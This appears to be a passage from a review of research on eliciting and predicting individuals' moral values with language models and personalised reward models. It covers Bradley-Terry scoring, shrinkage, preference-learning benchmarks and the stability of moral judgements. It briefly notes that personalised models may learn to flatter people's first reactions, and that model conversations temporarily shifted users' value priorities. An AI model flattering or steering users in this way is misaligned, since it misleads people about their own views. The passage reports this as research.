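A model can look for those missing conditions by asking questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. Depending on the version, it invented borderline cases, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. In the moral part of the experiment, it asked participants about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One participant saw no problem with stealing to feed their family, but objected to stealing to get back at the company that made the bread. A stated principle such as "stealing is acceptable in an emergency" might have left out the importance of motive.

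The experiment had 388 participants, who also judged emails and online articles in other versions of the task. Each spent up to five minutes answering questions or, in a comparison group, writing a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each participant would answer yes in new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability it gave to the participants' real answers.

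In the moral task, all three kinds of question produced significantly better predictions than no information about the person, but none did significantly better than the paragraph people wrote themselves. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage. Participants generally found answering the questions less demanding than writing, a practical benefit even if the predictions are no better. The test cases all concerned stolen bread, so the result doesn't show that five minutes of questions would help with an unrelated dilemma. A system could instead ask about that dilemma when it comes up.

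A model's questions might also influence the values they are meant to measure. Li and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the later judgements of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had written a paragraph. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a temporary effect on value priorities. In that study, 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

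On Schwartz's questionnaire, those who had talked to a model then put more weight on personal interests, mainly achievement and power, relative to obligations to others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale and had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. The two studies are compatible because one measured verdicts on particular cases and the other measured general priorities. But a profile completed straight after a conversation with a model could record a shift that fades within the hour. Asking Maria to review her profile a few days later would be a simple precaution worth taking before she relies on it for something she may not be able to correct later, such as her medical care.

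### When choices contradict principles

Even a principle someone wrote unprompted may not match their decisions. In Li and colleagues' email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". They had probably not thought of universities when they wrote the rule.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same gap in values. Forty-seven people filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and chose actions in more than 100 of the Reddit situations. Across the ten values, the group's average questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.41 with how often the group chose each value. This correlation compares ten group averages, so it does not show how well one person's scores predict that person's choices. Some of the mismatch was probably noise, since participants repeated their choice only 69% of the time when a situation came up again in the session.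 Someone might also have had another reason for choosing an action that the researchers had labelled "security".

If the aim is to predict what Maria would choose today, her past choices in similar cases are probably better evidence than her principles. The simple classifiers in the kidney experiment did well without any information about what people said they valued. If the aim is to predict her considered judgement, neither her choices nor her principles automatically take priority, because a principle may be a flattering description of herself and a choice may be a lapse she regrets.

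Sorensen and colleagues compare editing a profile to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Maria can do this with a readable profile if the system also shows her what the profile implies. For example, the system could show her that, under its interpretation, "family comes first" means she would lie to the police for her brother. She might accept that, add an exception for cases where somebody has been hurt, or decide that she never meant the principle to cover crimes.

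## Reward models fitted to one person

Maria's ranking of family, honesty and fairness didn't show how much weight she gives each one. A developer could estimate those weights by showing her pairs of answers and recording which she prefers. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, including ones she has never seen. AI companies already use reward models to train chatbots, usually with one model for everybody. More recently, researchers have tried to fit them to individuals, mostly using people's preferences between chatbot replies.

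### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_u(a) for the score that user u gives to answer a. Then:

probability that u prefers a to b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_u(a) − r_u(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If a's score is 1 higher, the probability is 73%; if it is 2 higher, 88%; and if it is 2 lower, 12%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

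Most developers drop the u and fit a single reward function r to everyone's choices. Suppose answer a is that paying kidney donors is acceptable, and answer b is that it is wrong. For 60 people in 100, a's reward is 2 higher than b's, so each of them has an 88% chance of preferring a. For the other 40, b's reward is 2 higher, so their chance of preferring a is 12%. Answer a then wins 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 58% of comparisons, and the best-fitting shared r puts a only 0.3 ahead. The model therefore gives everyone a 58% chance of preferring a. It represents strong disagreement as near-indifference, and more data of the same kind would only make the 0.3 estimate more precise.

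With three or more answers, a shared model can also favour a compromise over an answer that most people prefer to it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 51 people in 100 rank "acceptable" first, "it depends" second and "wrong" last, while the other 49 rank "it depends" first, "wrong" second and "acceptable" last. "Acceptable" wins 51% of its comparisons. "It depends" wins 49% of the time against "acceptable" but always beats "wrong", so it averages 74.5%. The shared model therefore ranks "it depends" first, even though a majority prefers "acceptable" to it.

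Pluralistic modelling tries to represent such disagreements instead of averaging them. One method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores, and a wide range can show that people disagree about it. But a model could predict exactly how a population splits on paying donors without being able to predict which side Maria is on. Personalised modelling tries to estimate r_u for her.

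### Ways to represent a user

Few people make enough choices to train a whole reward model. Personalised designs therefore share most of the model between users and estimate only a small part for each person.

Variational preference learning gives each user a latent variable, z, a list of numbers that the system infers from their choices. The score of an answer depends on both the answer and z. Nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers stand for, but the model may learn to ignore them and score each answer the same way for every user, a failure called posterior collapse. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in simulated control tasks, especially the longer and more complex ones.

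Another design gives each user a set of weights over shared features:

r_u(a) = w_u1 × φ_1(a) + w_u2 × φ_2(a) + ...

Each φ scores an answer on one feature, and its weight is how much the user cares about that feature. Suppose φ_1 measures respect for people's choices and φ_2 measures protection of the poor. The answer in favour of paying donors scores 2 points higher than the other answer on φ_1 and 1 point lower on φ_2. If Maria's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, its overall score is higher by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, which gives a 75% chance that she prefers it. If Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, its overall score is lower by 0.4, which gives a 40% chance that he prefers it.

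A real system usually learns the features from data too, and these may not match any value Maria would recognise. Kalra and colleagues' method learns them from anonymous choices by finding the main directions in which preferred options differ from rejected ones. It then estimates a new user's weights from their answers to a few questions.

A mixture model describes each user as a blend of prototypes, or typical users. The pluralistic alignment framework (PAL) learns a small number of prototypes and how much each user resembles them. Maria might be 80% one prototype and 20% another. Estimating her blend takes little evidence, but the blend may describe her badly if she combines views that no prototype combines.

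*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) infers a written persona of the user instead. An LLM looks at pairs of replies, guesses which reply in each pair the user preferred and explains why. The system keeps the explanations that came with correct guesses and tests different sets of them on some of the user's other choices. An LLM then writes a persona from the best set. The system also selects some of the user's past choices as examples, and an LLM judge uses the persona and examples to predict new choices.

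Maria could read and correct such a persona, as she could a value profile. But the explanations in it may be wrong even though they passed the test. A guess between two replies is right about half the time even when the explanation behind it is baseless, and most users have made only a handful of other choices to test the explanation on. Ryan and colleagues also point out that a choice between two replies doesn't show whether the person liked a reply for its content or its style.

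### How the crowd becomes the stand-in

All these designs use other people's choices to make up for missing evidence about the user. In a hypothetical example, a person's score is positive if they find paying donors acceptable and negative if they find it wrong. People's true scores average +1 with a variance of 1. Maria answers several differently worded questions about the practice, and her ratings average −1. The noise in each rating has a variance of 4.

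Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The crowd gets a weight of 1, and each of Maria's ratings gets a weight of ¼. After n ratings:

estimate = (1 × 1 + n/4 × (−1)) ÷ (1 + n/4)

| Maria's ratings | Estimated score | Probability that she finds payment acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 84% |
| 2 | +0.33 | 66% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | −0.50 | 16% |

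After two ratings, the model still predicts that Maria approves of paying donors, although her ratings average to disapproval. It now uses the average person's view as a substitute for hers, in place of the model default. Even after 12 ratings, the estimate is only −0.5, halfway between zero and her average of −1.

Statisticians call this pull shrinkage, and it reduces the average error. If the assumptions are right, the average squared error across all users after two ratings is 0.67, compared with 2 if the model ignored the crowd and used only each person's two ratings. But shrinkage improves predictions for most people while making them worse for unusual ones, so Maria again has to provide the evidence that she differs from the crowd.

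The crowd has less influence on the estimate where people differ more. If the crowd's variance were 4 instead of 1, a single rating of −1 would bring the estimate to zero. A developer should therefore estimate the variance separately for each subject, since people may agree closely about breaking promises and hardly at all about paying donors. Using the same variance for every subject would give the crowd too much influence on the questions where people disagree most.

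### Keeping an uncertainty estimate for each user

The estimate of zero after four ratings could describe someone who is neutral or someone the model knows little about. A single number can't distinguish the two, so *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a Gaussian distribution. The mean estimates the user's preferences, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is.

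The system turns each of the user's choices into a Gaussian and combines these by adding their precisions. Three choices with a variance of 3 each give a combined variance of 1, and twelve give 0.25. The system then compares the user's Gaussian with several shared preference types, also represented as Gaussians, and gives more weight to the closest types. This deliberately uses other people's data, but it pulls the user's estimate towards a type of person instead of one overall average.

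The system also makes its predictions less confident when the features disagree about a pair of answers. It replaces the lead in the Bradley-Terry formula with:

adjusted lead = lead ÷ √(1 + π × variance ÷ 8)

The variance here measures how much the features' separate leads differ from the overall lead. Maria's separate leads are +2 and −1, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an overall lead of 1.1 and a variance of 1.89. The adjusted lead is therefore 0.83, and her chance of preferring the answer in favour of payment falls from 75% to 70%.

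Lee and colleagues tested the system on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people from many countries discussed values and controversial subjects with chatbots and rated the replies. It predicted 61.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 60.1% for a shared reward model. The gain was larger for simulated users with very diverse preferences, where accuracy rose from 90.4% to 95.3%.

Calibration improved more clearly. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. But well-calibrated predictions can still carry little information. The Brier score improved only from 0.240 to 0.224, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

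Both of the system's measures of uncertainty are imperfect for predicting Maria's values. Because precisions add, each new choice narrows her Gaussian even if it contradicts the others. The system can allow for contradictions only by giving individual choices wide Gaussians. It sometimes seems to do this, since in one example a user with varied preferences got a wider Gaussian than a more consistent user with the same number of choices. The other measure, the adjustment to the lead, cut Maria's probability from 75% to 70% even though the example assumed her weights were known exactly, so the cut reflected a conflict between things she cares about rather than ignorance about her. Asking her more questions might resolve ignorance but not the conflict, so a system that uses these measures to decide when to decline would need to distinguish the two.

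### Why the other users need to differ

How well a shared model can represent Maria also depends on who else is in the data. Suppose every other user weights respect for choice and protection of the poor equally, at 0.5 each, and the model overrates an answer by 1 on respect for choice and underrates it by 1 on protection. The two errors cancel for all of these users, so their choices can't reveal the mistake, though the choices of users with unequal weights could have. If Maria then joins with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model overrates the answer for her by 0.4.

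*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when the users are diverse enough. It assumes that shared features and individual weights fully describe everyone's preferences, and that each user has a clear best answer to each question. It measures regret, which is how much worse the system's chosen answer is for the user than their best one.

Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change somebody's best answer. They don't need to cover any other directions. When the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current estimate has total regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When it fails, the worst-case total regret of every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Kang therefore calls user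 diversity both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

The condition also makes learning from a fixed dataset efficient. The number of choices needed grows with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted, so reducing expected regret a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, takes only about twice as many choices.

The theorems cover users already in the data, while the example with Maria extends the reasoning to a newcomer. A model can learn the features from diverse users, but it still needs evidence from Maria to learn her weights. The theory also describes what happens with a lot of data. Kang's main simulation had 10 users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, while real users in this research typically supply between 7 and 22 choices. These results therefore don't show that personalisation will work for people with short records, and Kang acknowledges that experiments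 comparing personalised models with shared ones have had mixed results.

### Tests on chatbot replies

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench from 723 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. They included only users with at least five comparisons. From those users' data, they kept questions where personal taste seemed likely to matter and pairs of replies on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. A typical Chatbot Arena user had 7 comparisons, and a typical PRISM user had 22.

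These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested on every method below:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, told nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge with a list of facts about the user | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| LLM judge with a persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| LLM judge with examples of the user's choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| LLM judge with a persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
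| One reward model for everybody | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| One reward model, plus personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The reported improvements of up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM come from comparing the best versions of the method with LLM judges. In this table, all of the gain came from the user's past choices. A persona alone was no better than giving the judge no information about the user, and adding one to the past choices did not improve the results. Smaller models did better with personas when they used instructions that the larger model had helped to write.

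The shared reward model beat every LLM judge by a wide margin. It also beat three personalised designs, including variational preference learning and PAL, at each model size where the researchers tested them. That test favoured the shared model, because it could train on thousands of comparisons from users with too little history for the other methods. Adding personas to the shared model was a cleaner test of personalisation, and it changed accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error. As with survey answers, knowing what people in general prefer was more useful than the available evidence about the individual.

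The personas did contain some information about their users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and another LLM judged whether the personas matched these statements. With the 70B model, 56% of personas matched their own user's statement, but about 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen user's. Most of the apparent fit therefore came from descriptions that would suit many people. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison, up to 15, the most the researchers tested.

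*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a different benchmark with a similar name. It contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, an LLM wrote one reply to satisfy the list and another to avoid it. The best reward model chose the intended reply 75.9% of the time in its best subject area, without seeing anything about the user.

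A model can beat chance in this way because many personal wishes are also common ones. In one example, the user wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would find useful. Human raters also gave the preferred replies higher marks for general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected replies. The replies differed in style too, and simple programs that used only style could pick the preferred reply 61% to 65% of the time.

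Giving standard reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained another model to turn those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes. With that list, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it. With the user's true list, an LLM was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working out what the user wants. That seems right, but the LLM's score exaggerates how easy it is to judge replies once the wishes are known, because the same LLM had written the replies to follow or avoid the true list.

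### What fifty examples can do

Other results seem to show that a reward model can learn a person's preferences quickly. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a model made up of several small scorers, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert counts for a given question. They trained the router to use few experts at a time and the experts to differ from one another. To adapt the model to a new preference, they changed only the router.

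With 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. A conventional version, whose experts behaved similarly, gained 9.6 points. Making the experts more distinct therefore seems to make them easier to recombine.

But each "preference" in this test was a single quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, not a person. All 50 examples favoured the same quality, and the model started below chance because people in general often prefer the opposite reply. Its accuracy on humour rose from about 30% to 81%. A person's choices reflect many qualities at once, and the importance of each quality changes with the question. When Wang and colleagues adapted the model to simulated users, its accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, while the conventional version's accuracy fell.

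### Reflecting before the model learns

All these methods take a person's choices as given. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) instead try to help people work out what they think while the model learns from them. Their system shows someone a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks them to explain what is right or wrong with each. An LLM then suggests which features the person seems to be using, along with others they could consider. The person responds and can revise their view. Next, the system asks about a case where its prediction is most uncertain. Finally, an LLM uses the whole conversation as the reward model for judging new cases.

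The researchers tried this with 30 people at the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully as it collected apples on a small simulated farm. The other nine decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Conversations lasted 16 to 18 minutes on average, and each person then judged 50 cases. For comparison, they gave the same LLM, GPT-3.5, examples with the person's explanations but without the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on people's judgements.

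| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| LLM without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| LLM with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 judgements from every person | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue raised accuracy by 9 points for respectful behaviour (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points for the dilemmas (4 to 27). The evidence for the dilemmas is weaker because only nine people took part.

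People disagreed so much about respectful behaviour that the network trained on everyone's judgements did no better than chance. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own part of the farm, while others used up to seven criteria. Predictions based on a conversation about four examples were more accurate than those of a network trained on 30, probably because people could state rules that would take many examples to infer.

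For the dilemmas, 30 judgements worked much better than the conversation. The shared network was almost as accurate as the individual networks, so much of what the individual networks learned was probably common to the group, as in the kidney experiment. Eight of the nine participants cared about minimising deaths, and eight cared about obeying traffic rules.

The dialogue may also have changed the views it was meant to discover. Several participants said that the system's suggestions led them to revise their definition of respect, and everyone judged the test cases after the conversation. The reflective system could therefore have had an advantage because it helped shape the answers. If Maria adopts a criterion because an LLM suggested it, the model will predict her later judgements better, but it won't be clear whether she has moved towards her considered judgement or just accepted a suggestion.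 To check, researchers could randomly assign people to the dialogue, wait a few weeks, and test whether the new judgements last.

### From preferred replies to moral judgements

Apart from Blair and colleagues' dilemmas, the tests with real people mostly measure which chatbot replies they like, and those preferences often have little to do with morality. When Ryan and colleagues grouped their Chatbot Arena personas by theme, 93 valued analytical depth and 82 valued structured information, while only 8 showed social or environmental concerns. A reward model fitted to such choices might learn that Maria likes short answers with examples but nothing about her view of paying donors.

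PRISM comes closer because its conversations were about values and controversies. But preferring a reply is different from agreeing with it. Maria might think paying donors is acceptable and still prefer a reply that explains both sides, or one that argues well against her. A reward model fitted to those choices would correctly predict which replies she likes but could still get her view wrong. Personalised models may also learn to tell people what they want to hear, as Ryan and colleagues warn. A reply that flatters Maria's first reaction could score higher than one that states what she would conclude after thinking about it.

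Preferences also depend on the situation. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, argue that personalised reward models often mix a person's stable traits with what they wanted in one conversation. If Maria asks for blunt advice before a deadline, the model may wrongly infer that she always prefers bluntness. Their system tries to separate the two by matching each choice to one of a limited set of traits shared across users, then combining those traits with the new situation. That could help a model predict that someone who likes directness at work will also like it when shopping, but it can't supply a moral view that none of the person's choices expressed.

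Researchers could fit a reward model to a person's choices between chatbot replies and test how much better it predicts that person's verdicts on moral cases than a model fitted to another user's choices. None of these studies ran that test, so a developer who wants to predict Maria's moral judgements has better reason to collect her choices between moral verdicts, including on cases where she is likely to disagree with most people.

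## When the person is undecided, inconsistent or changing

Even Maria's choices between moral verdicts would be a poor guide to her values if she chose differently every week or would rather not choose at all. There are several reasons a full record might not yield one answer, and more data can't fix all of them.

Maria may have no view on paying kidney donors, either because she has never thought about it or because she has and still can't decide. She may have a view but answer differently depending on her mood. Her commitments to free choice and to protecting poor people may support opposite answers. Or she may have changed her mind, so her record contains a clear answer from 2015 and the opposite one from 2025.

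| Why there is no single answer | What more data can do |
|---|---|
| Maria has no view | Show that she is undecided, but not supply a view |
| Her answers vary from day to day | Reveal her usual answer, if she has one |
| Her commitments conflict | Reveal how she weighs them, if she has settled on any weights |
| She has changed her mind | Show which answer is current, if the evidence is dated |

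Asking repeatedly helps most when a person's answers vary from day to day. Suppose Maria says on 80% of days that paying donors is wrong. Asking her once carries a 20% chance of recording her less usual answer, and asking on five separate days and taking the majority lowers that chance to 6%. If she gives each answer on half of all days, asking more often can only confirm that she has no usual answer.

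### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this variation by questioning people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

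People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 90% of the time on pairs that divided participants. Boerstler and colleagues report that choices on controversial pairs changed 10% to 18% of the time, but the range is 10% to 14% for the pairs that met their own definition of controversial.

These figures count departures from a person's usual choice, so they understate how often two answers will differ. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, and their answers are independent, two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

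Some people were much less stable than others. In the larger of the two experiments, individuals made their usual choice on a divisive pair anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time, and only 5 of 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Both samples were small because many recruits dropped out or skipped sessions, which left 52 of 82 people in the larger experiment's analysis and 19 of 30 in the other's.

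The closer the decision was, the more often people changed their answers. To measure closeness, the researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each detail, then scored both patients with those weights and compared the scores. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual one.

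That analysis was partly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs were also used to estimate the weights. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this by estimating the weights only from pairs that people saw once. They followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found the same pattern. People departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. A model fitted to Maria's choices could therefore estimate where she is likely to waver, even if it couldn't predict what she would choose on a particular day.

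People's moral judgements also vary outside kidney allocation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save others, then asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was 8% for the dilemma in which a surgeon could kill a patient for their organs and 20% for the one in which someone could divert poisonous gas towards a single worker. More than half of participants switched sides on at least one dilemma.

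### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose Maria answers the same question ten times. If she says "wrong" five times and then "acceptable" five times, she has probably changed her mind. If the two answers alternate, she probably hasn't. Both records give a stability score of 50%, so researchers need to look at the order of the answers.

Three answers are enough for a simple test. Suppose Maria says "wrong" with the same probability p every time, and each answer is independent of the last. The probability that her second answer differs from her first and her third answer then matches the second is:

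p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

The probability that her second answer differs from her first and her third returns to the first is also p(1 − p). When her first two answers differ, she would therefore keep the new one half the time if the difference were only noise, whatever p is, and nearly every time if she had really changed her mind.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again as people who hadn't switched had of switching for the first time. The researchers conclude that most changes did not last, but the odds ratio doesn't show how many people switched back. Only 12% of all answers switched sides between the second and third rounds, so a rough calculation suggests that about a third of the earlier switchers switched again.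 Some of the changes may therefore have been real.

Only 16% of people said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, and these people accounted for about 19% of the switches between the first two rounds. People are often wrong about why they changed their answers, so this is only modest evidence that most of the changes were arbitrary.

Researchers can also fit a separate model to each session and see whether the models differ. But two models can disagree even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 choices don't fully determine anyone's rule. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by generating choices from a fixed rule. In the larger experiment, models fitted to different sessions of the fixed rule disagreed on 11% of all possible pairs of patients, while models fitted to different sessions of the same real person disagreed on 20%.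 More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore arise even if the person were perfectly consistent.

Keswani and colleagues found that session models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, and that people who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely on fewer details in later sessions. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and started ignoring things they cared about. A developer would want to follow the change in the first case and disregard it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons.

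Instability also made people harder to predict. The team split participants at the median by how consistently they answered repeated pairs, and again by how much their session models agreed. Small neural networks fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the less stable half of both splits than for people in the more stable half of both. Some of this gap is inevitable, since no model can predict random answers.

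For the least stable group, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests. Constant noise would cause as many errors later as early on, so the increase suggests that some of these people were changing how they decided, for good reasons or bad. A model should give more weight to Maria's recent answers if she has changed her mind, but doing so throws away useful evidence if her answers are only noisy.

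These studies have overlapping research teams, and the follow-ups lasted a few weeks at most. They show how much moral answers vary in the short term, but not how much a person's values change over ten years.

### What a coin flip can reveal

A person can also give a stable answer while undecided. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, showed two groups the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

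The tenth pair shows what a forced choice conceals:

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 22 | 5 | 35 |
| Had to choose | 54 | 6 | – |

If the people who wanted a coin flip had no leaning, they would have split about evenly when forced to choose, and the more popular patient would have received about 64% of the votes. That patient received 90%. Most of the undecided people probably leaned slightly toward that patient, and forcing them to choose made the group look nearly unanimous even though most of its members had preferred not to choose.

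Suppose Maria slightly favours the patient who drinks less but thinks the difference is too small to decide who lives. If she has to choose, she may pick that patient every time, so even ten sessions of questions wouldn't show that she would rather leave the decision to chance. A model trained on her choices would treat this slight leaning like a firm conviction.

A coin flip can also mean several things. Maria may think the patients are too similar to choose between, that both deserve the kidney, or that she has no right to decide. She may even firmly believe that a lottery is the only fair method, in which case the coin flip is her moral judgement.

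In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues tried to identify such reasons from the choices of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. They fitted several models of indecision to each person's choices. A model in which people flip the coin when the patients are too similar fitted best for 29 people, and one in which they flip it when both patients are strong candidates fitted best for 22. A model in which people flip it unless one patient is better in every respect was not the best fit for anyone. The team had only 20 answers from each person, so the conclusion that people's reasons differ is more reliable than the exact numbers. Asking Maria what she means by a coin flip would be simpler than inferring it from her choices.

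Dickerson and colleagues gave several LLMs 14 pairs of patients from the same research and found that the models rarely chose to flip a coin. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people. Replacing "flip a coin" with options such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Newer models may behave differently.

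The team then fine-tuned four smaller models on choices that included coin flips. All four began flipping the coin only after this training. For the best model, Qwen-3-14B, accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 45% to 66%. But the models were often wrong about when people were undecided. More than 60% of their coin flips were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

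One likely reason is that the training data again didn't identify who made each choice, so the models could learn which pairs people in general find difficult, but not which ones Maria does. A model that often expresses uncertainty may therefore still be substituting the average person's indecision for hers.

### Testing a prediction of considered judgement

If Maria is undecided today, she might still reach a view after learning more. To test whether a model can predict that view, researchers would need to record the model's prediction, give her the information and time to reflect, and then ask what she thinks. They should ask again a few weeks later to see whether her answer lasts.

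They would also need a control group. Suppose 20 in 100 people change their verdict on paying donors after reading about it, but 15 in 100 who read nothing change theirs over the same period. A model that always predicts no change would be right about 80% of the readers without using any information about them. Most of the changes would probably have happened anyway, so a useful model would have to identify the few people whose verdict the information was likely to change, and predict their new verdict.

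Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest encouraging reflection by having people read arguments against their own judgements between rounds. They cite earlier experiments in which people sometimes changed a moral view after encountering a strong counter-argument or noticing that the view conflicted with a principle they held. A researcher could add individual predictions to such an experiment with little extra work.

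*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict how people's opinions would respond to a change in a policy. The 54 participants explained their views on health care, surveillance cameras and zoning to a chatbot and filled in a questionnaire that included questions about such changes. One question asked what they would think of surveillance cameras if the footage was kept for only two days and checked only after problems. Models then predicted the new ratings of the policy and of the reasons behind it. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale, or one point on a five-point scale.

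| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on changed opinions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 43.1% |
| The commonest answer | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with another person's interview | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another subject | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's evidence on the same subject | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the person's evidence on the same subject | 68.6% |
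| The person's own answers two weeks later | 85.7% |

Evidence on the same subject improved GPT-4o's predictions by 23 points over demographic facts, but left them only five points above the majority baseline. Evidence about the same person on another subject helped much less. This gives little reason to think the model had learned how each person revises their opinions in general, because then knowing how someone thinks about surveillance should have helped it predict how they would respond to new facts about zoning.

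Models often failed to predict that an opinion would change. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's opinion would change only 49% of the time, but it predicted the direction of change with 89% accuracy. In a separate test, adding interview material moved accuracy on changed opinions by less than one point.

The comparison with people's own later answers is rough because it includes only 13 participants. A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues asked people to imagine how their opinions would change instead of observing whether they changed after reflection. Many of the questions also altered the policy itself. If Maria opposes cameras that store footage for years but accepts ones that delete it after two days, she may have held the same view all along. The experiment is therefore a useful test of whether a model can find the conditions attached to someone's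 opinion, but it doesn't show that the model can predict their considered judgement.

Deliberative polls come closer to the right design. The organisers survey a sample of people, give them briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. Before the discussions begin, a researcher could record a prediction of each participant's final answers. The researcher would need a comparison group that answered both surveys without the briefing material or discussions. Even a successful prediction would apply only to the material and discussions the organisers had arranged.

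### When reflection could end in several places

Maria might come to accept payment for kidneys if she first meets people waiting for one, and reject it if she first meets donors who sold one to pay off a debt. If the first meeting shapes how she interprets the second, her view could depend on their order, even though she hears the same facts. A system that chose what she heard could then steer her to a conclusion and present it as her considered judgement. Horne's objection about Greenie's several ideal selves is therefore a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

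Unstable answers make the problem worse. If Maria's judgement of a case changes from one week to the next, the principles she reaches through reflective equilibrium may depend on which week she starts.

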